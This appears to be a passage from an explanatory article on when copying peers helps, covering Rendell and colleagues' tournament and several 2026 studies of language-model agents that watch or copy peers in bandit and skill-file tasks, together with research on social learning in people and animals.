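Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, studied this conflict with a computer tournament that offered a €10,000 prize and drew 104 strategies. Simulated agents faced 100 possible behaviours whose payoffs changed over time. In each round, an agent could learn the payoff of a behaviour it didn't know, observe what another agent was doing, or perform a behaviour it knew, which was the only move that earned a payoff.

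The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observing others, and gave less weight to older information. Its reliance on observation surprised the organisers, because observing took no less time than learning alone and was prone to error. In the first stage, 53% of observations gave the observer no new information.

Observing others worked well because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, which filtered out the bad ones. The payoffs came from an exponential distribution, in which most payoffs are low and a few are high. If the average payoff is 1, the best of five behaviours has an expected payoff of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. Copying an agent that knows five behaviours is therefore much better than trying one at random, even if the copier knows nothing else about the agent. When Rendell and colleagues removed this filter from the simulation, strategies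 that relied on copying did badly.

The strategies that did best in the tournament tended to earn less when everyone in a population used the same one. Heavy copiers did well by using other agents' discoveries.

### Ten agents and 25 options

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) adapted the tournament for language models. Ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option had a fixed average payoff, but payoffs varied around it. Before choosing, an agent could look at one peer's previous choice and payoff. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round for both deciding whom to watch and choosing an option, and it earned nothing if it ran out before choosing. Solo populations, in which agents couldn't watch anyone, provided the baseline that the map experiment lacked.

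The researchers first confirmed that watching peers could help. They wrote a program that estimates each option's payoff, adds a bonus that shrinks as it tries the option more often, and picks the option with the highest total. A second version uses the same rule to decide whether to watch a peer, and which one. This version earned 25.7 more points per agent than the solo version, mainly because it found good options sooner.

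Three language models then played in the same eight environments. The table shows how their results changed when they could watch peers. The third column gives the smallest effect that an experiment of this size would detect 80% of the time, calculated with the paper's formula.

| Player | Change in total reward | Smallest change likely to be detected | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
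| Program | +25.7 | 9 | Uses no tokens |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.8 | 65 | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +5.0 | 87 | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −61.6 | 126 | −52% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that the models, unlike the program, don't benefit from their peers. The data don't fully support this for Qwen and Ministral, because their results varied so much between environments that the experiment would probably have missed a gain as large as the program's. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only statistically significant change in the models' results was GPT-OSS's loss of reward per token. When the researchers compared populations at equal token use, no difference was significant.

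When GPT-OSS chose an option it had learned from a peer, that option was better on average than the best one it had found itself in 93.2% of comparable cases. Copying worse options was therefore rare, and it was not how the models failed. But an agent that starts copying early has tried few options itself, so its own best is easy to beat. The figure also leaves out occasions when the agent should have copied and didn't.

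The researchers identify two other problems. The first is that agents stopped exploring. When they could watch peers, GPT-OSS populations soon used far fewer options than solo populations did, and Qwen populations used fewer for much of the game.

Second, some agents ran out of tokens while deciding whether and whom to watch. Qwen's agents completed a choice in 81% of rounds when they could watch peers, compared with 98% when they couldn't. Their total reward was about the same in both cases, so they earned about 23% more per completed choice when they could watch. Watching may have improved the choices Qwen's agents completed while causing them to miss more rounds, although the rounds they completed may also have been easier.

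### Two remedies

Jha and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem, both in solo populations and in those that could watch peers. To stop agents from running out of tokens, they reserved half of the tokens for the choice. The share of choices that Qwen's agents completed then rose by 19.5 percentage points. To increase exploration, they blocked watching in a random 15% of turns and made the agent pick an option it had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS's agents then used a wider range of options.

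Both remedies fixed the problem they were aimed at, but neither made agents that could watch peers reliably better than solo agents given the same treatment. With reserved tokens, Qwen and Ministral gained a little from watching, but GPT-OSS still did worse. With forced exploration, Ministral's solo agents gained 1.03 points per round, while its agents that could watch peers gained only 0.33. One reason may be that forced exploration also raised the share of choices agents failed to complete, by 12 percentage points for those that could watch peers and about 4 for solo agents.

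The researchers infer that agents must also weigh what they learn from peers against what they find themselves. This inference is plausible, but they reached it by elimination and tested each remedy separately. An agent that lacks both tokens and variety might need both at once.

Another of their experiments complicates the explanation that too little exploration lowers reward. When options were effectively unlimited, watching peers reduced the number that all three models discovered for themselves. GPT-OSS still earned 0.82 more points per round (standard error 0.47) when it watched peers and payoffs were stable. This gain is uncertain, but there is no sign that the lost exploration lowered its reward within 100 rounds.

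### When copying pays

Comparing agents that chose to copy with agents that chose not to can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Jha and colleagues avoided this in a further experiment by assigning when agents copied. Groups of five agents wrote and revised skill files, which are instructions an agent reads before attempting a task. An agent could improve its own file or copy a peer's. An agent's score was the share of new test questions on which its answer met every stated requirement.

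When agents decided for themselves when to copy, access to peers did not reliably improve accuracy at equal token use. It did let GPT-OSS-120B use a third fewer tokens for learning, and it helped GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, improve sooner. Copying also reduced variety. By the end, the files of all five GPT-OSS agents usually descended from a single early revision, while the files of five agents working alone had an average of 4.8 separate lines of descent.

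The researchers then gave every agent four chances to copy, either all within the first ten rounds or spread over the 49 rounds of learning. GLM finished 2.4 percentage points higher when the chances were spread out. It also finished 3.0 points above solo agents, though that estimate is less precise. GPT-OSS showed a similar but unreliable difference between the two schedules.

Peers had less to offer at the start. About 21% of the files that GLM's agents copied early were still the starting file that every agent had been given, compared with 4% when copying was spread out. *Copy or collaborate?*, a study of simulated problem-solvers, likewise found that copying too early makes a group conform before it has explored enough, while copying later spreads the best solution without this problem.

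Agents must also choose whom to copy, and they may settle on someone too quickly. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated 50 tasks in a row, choosing each time between two peers, one of which was better. In most of the 30 runs, they settled on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and hardly ever tried the other again. A standard algorithm tried both and then settled on the better peer. In the skill-file experiment, both models mostly watched the peers listed first, although those peers' files scored no better than the rest. The order of the list never changed, so the models may have been responding to position.

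### Selective copying in people and animals

Biologists call rules about when and whom to copy "social learning strategies" (Laland, 2004). Many animals copy only when their own information is unreliable, out of date or hard to collect, according to *Testing differential use of payoff-biased social learning strategies in children and chimpanzees*. People also copy when uncertain. *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments* found that people looked up more of what others had done after moving to a new region or when conditions changed. Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017), in *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, found that new ways of getting at food spread among wild capuchin monkeys because the monkeys copied successful techniques. Wisdom, Song and Goldstone (2013), in *Social Learning Strategies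 in a Networked Group*, found that people consider their peers' payoffs, how popular a solution is and how similar it is to their own. People are not an ideal standard, though, because they copy less than they should in most laboratory tasks, as Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026) notes in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*.

In the skill-file experiment, GLM copied mostly near the start, which resembles copying when uncertain. But its peers were just as uncertain then, and the timing experiment suggests that it would have done better to wait. The evidence that models copy successful peers is weaker. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* describes an online quiz in which people who copied more scored higher when they could see who had been successful or often copied. There was no strong evidence of this link when they couldn't see either. The default agents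 on the map could see all their neighbours' earnings, but how often they copied was only weakly related to their own payoff.
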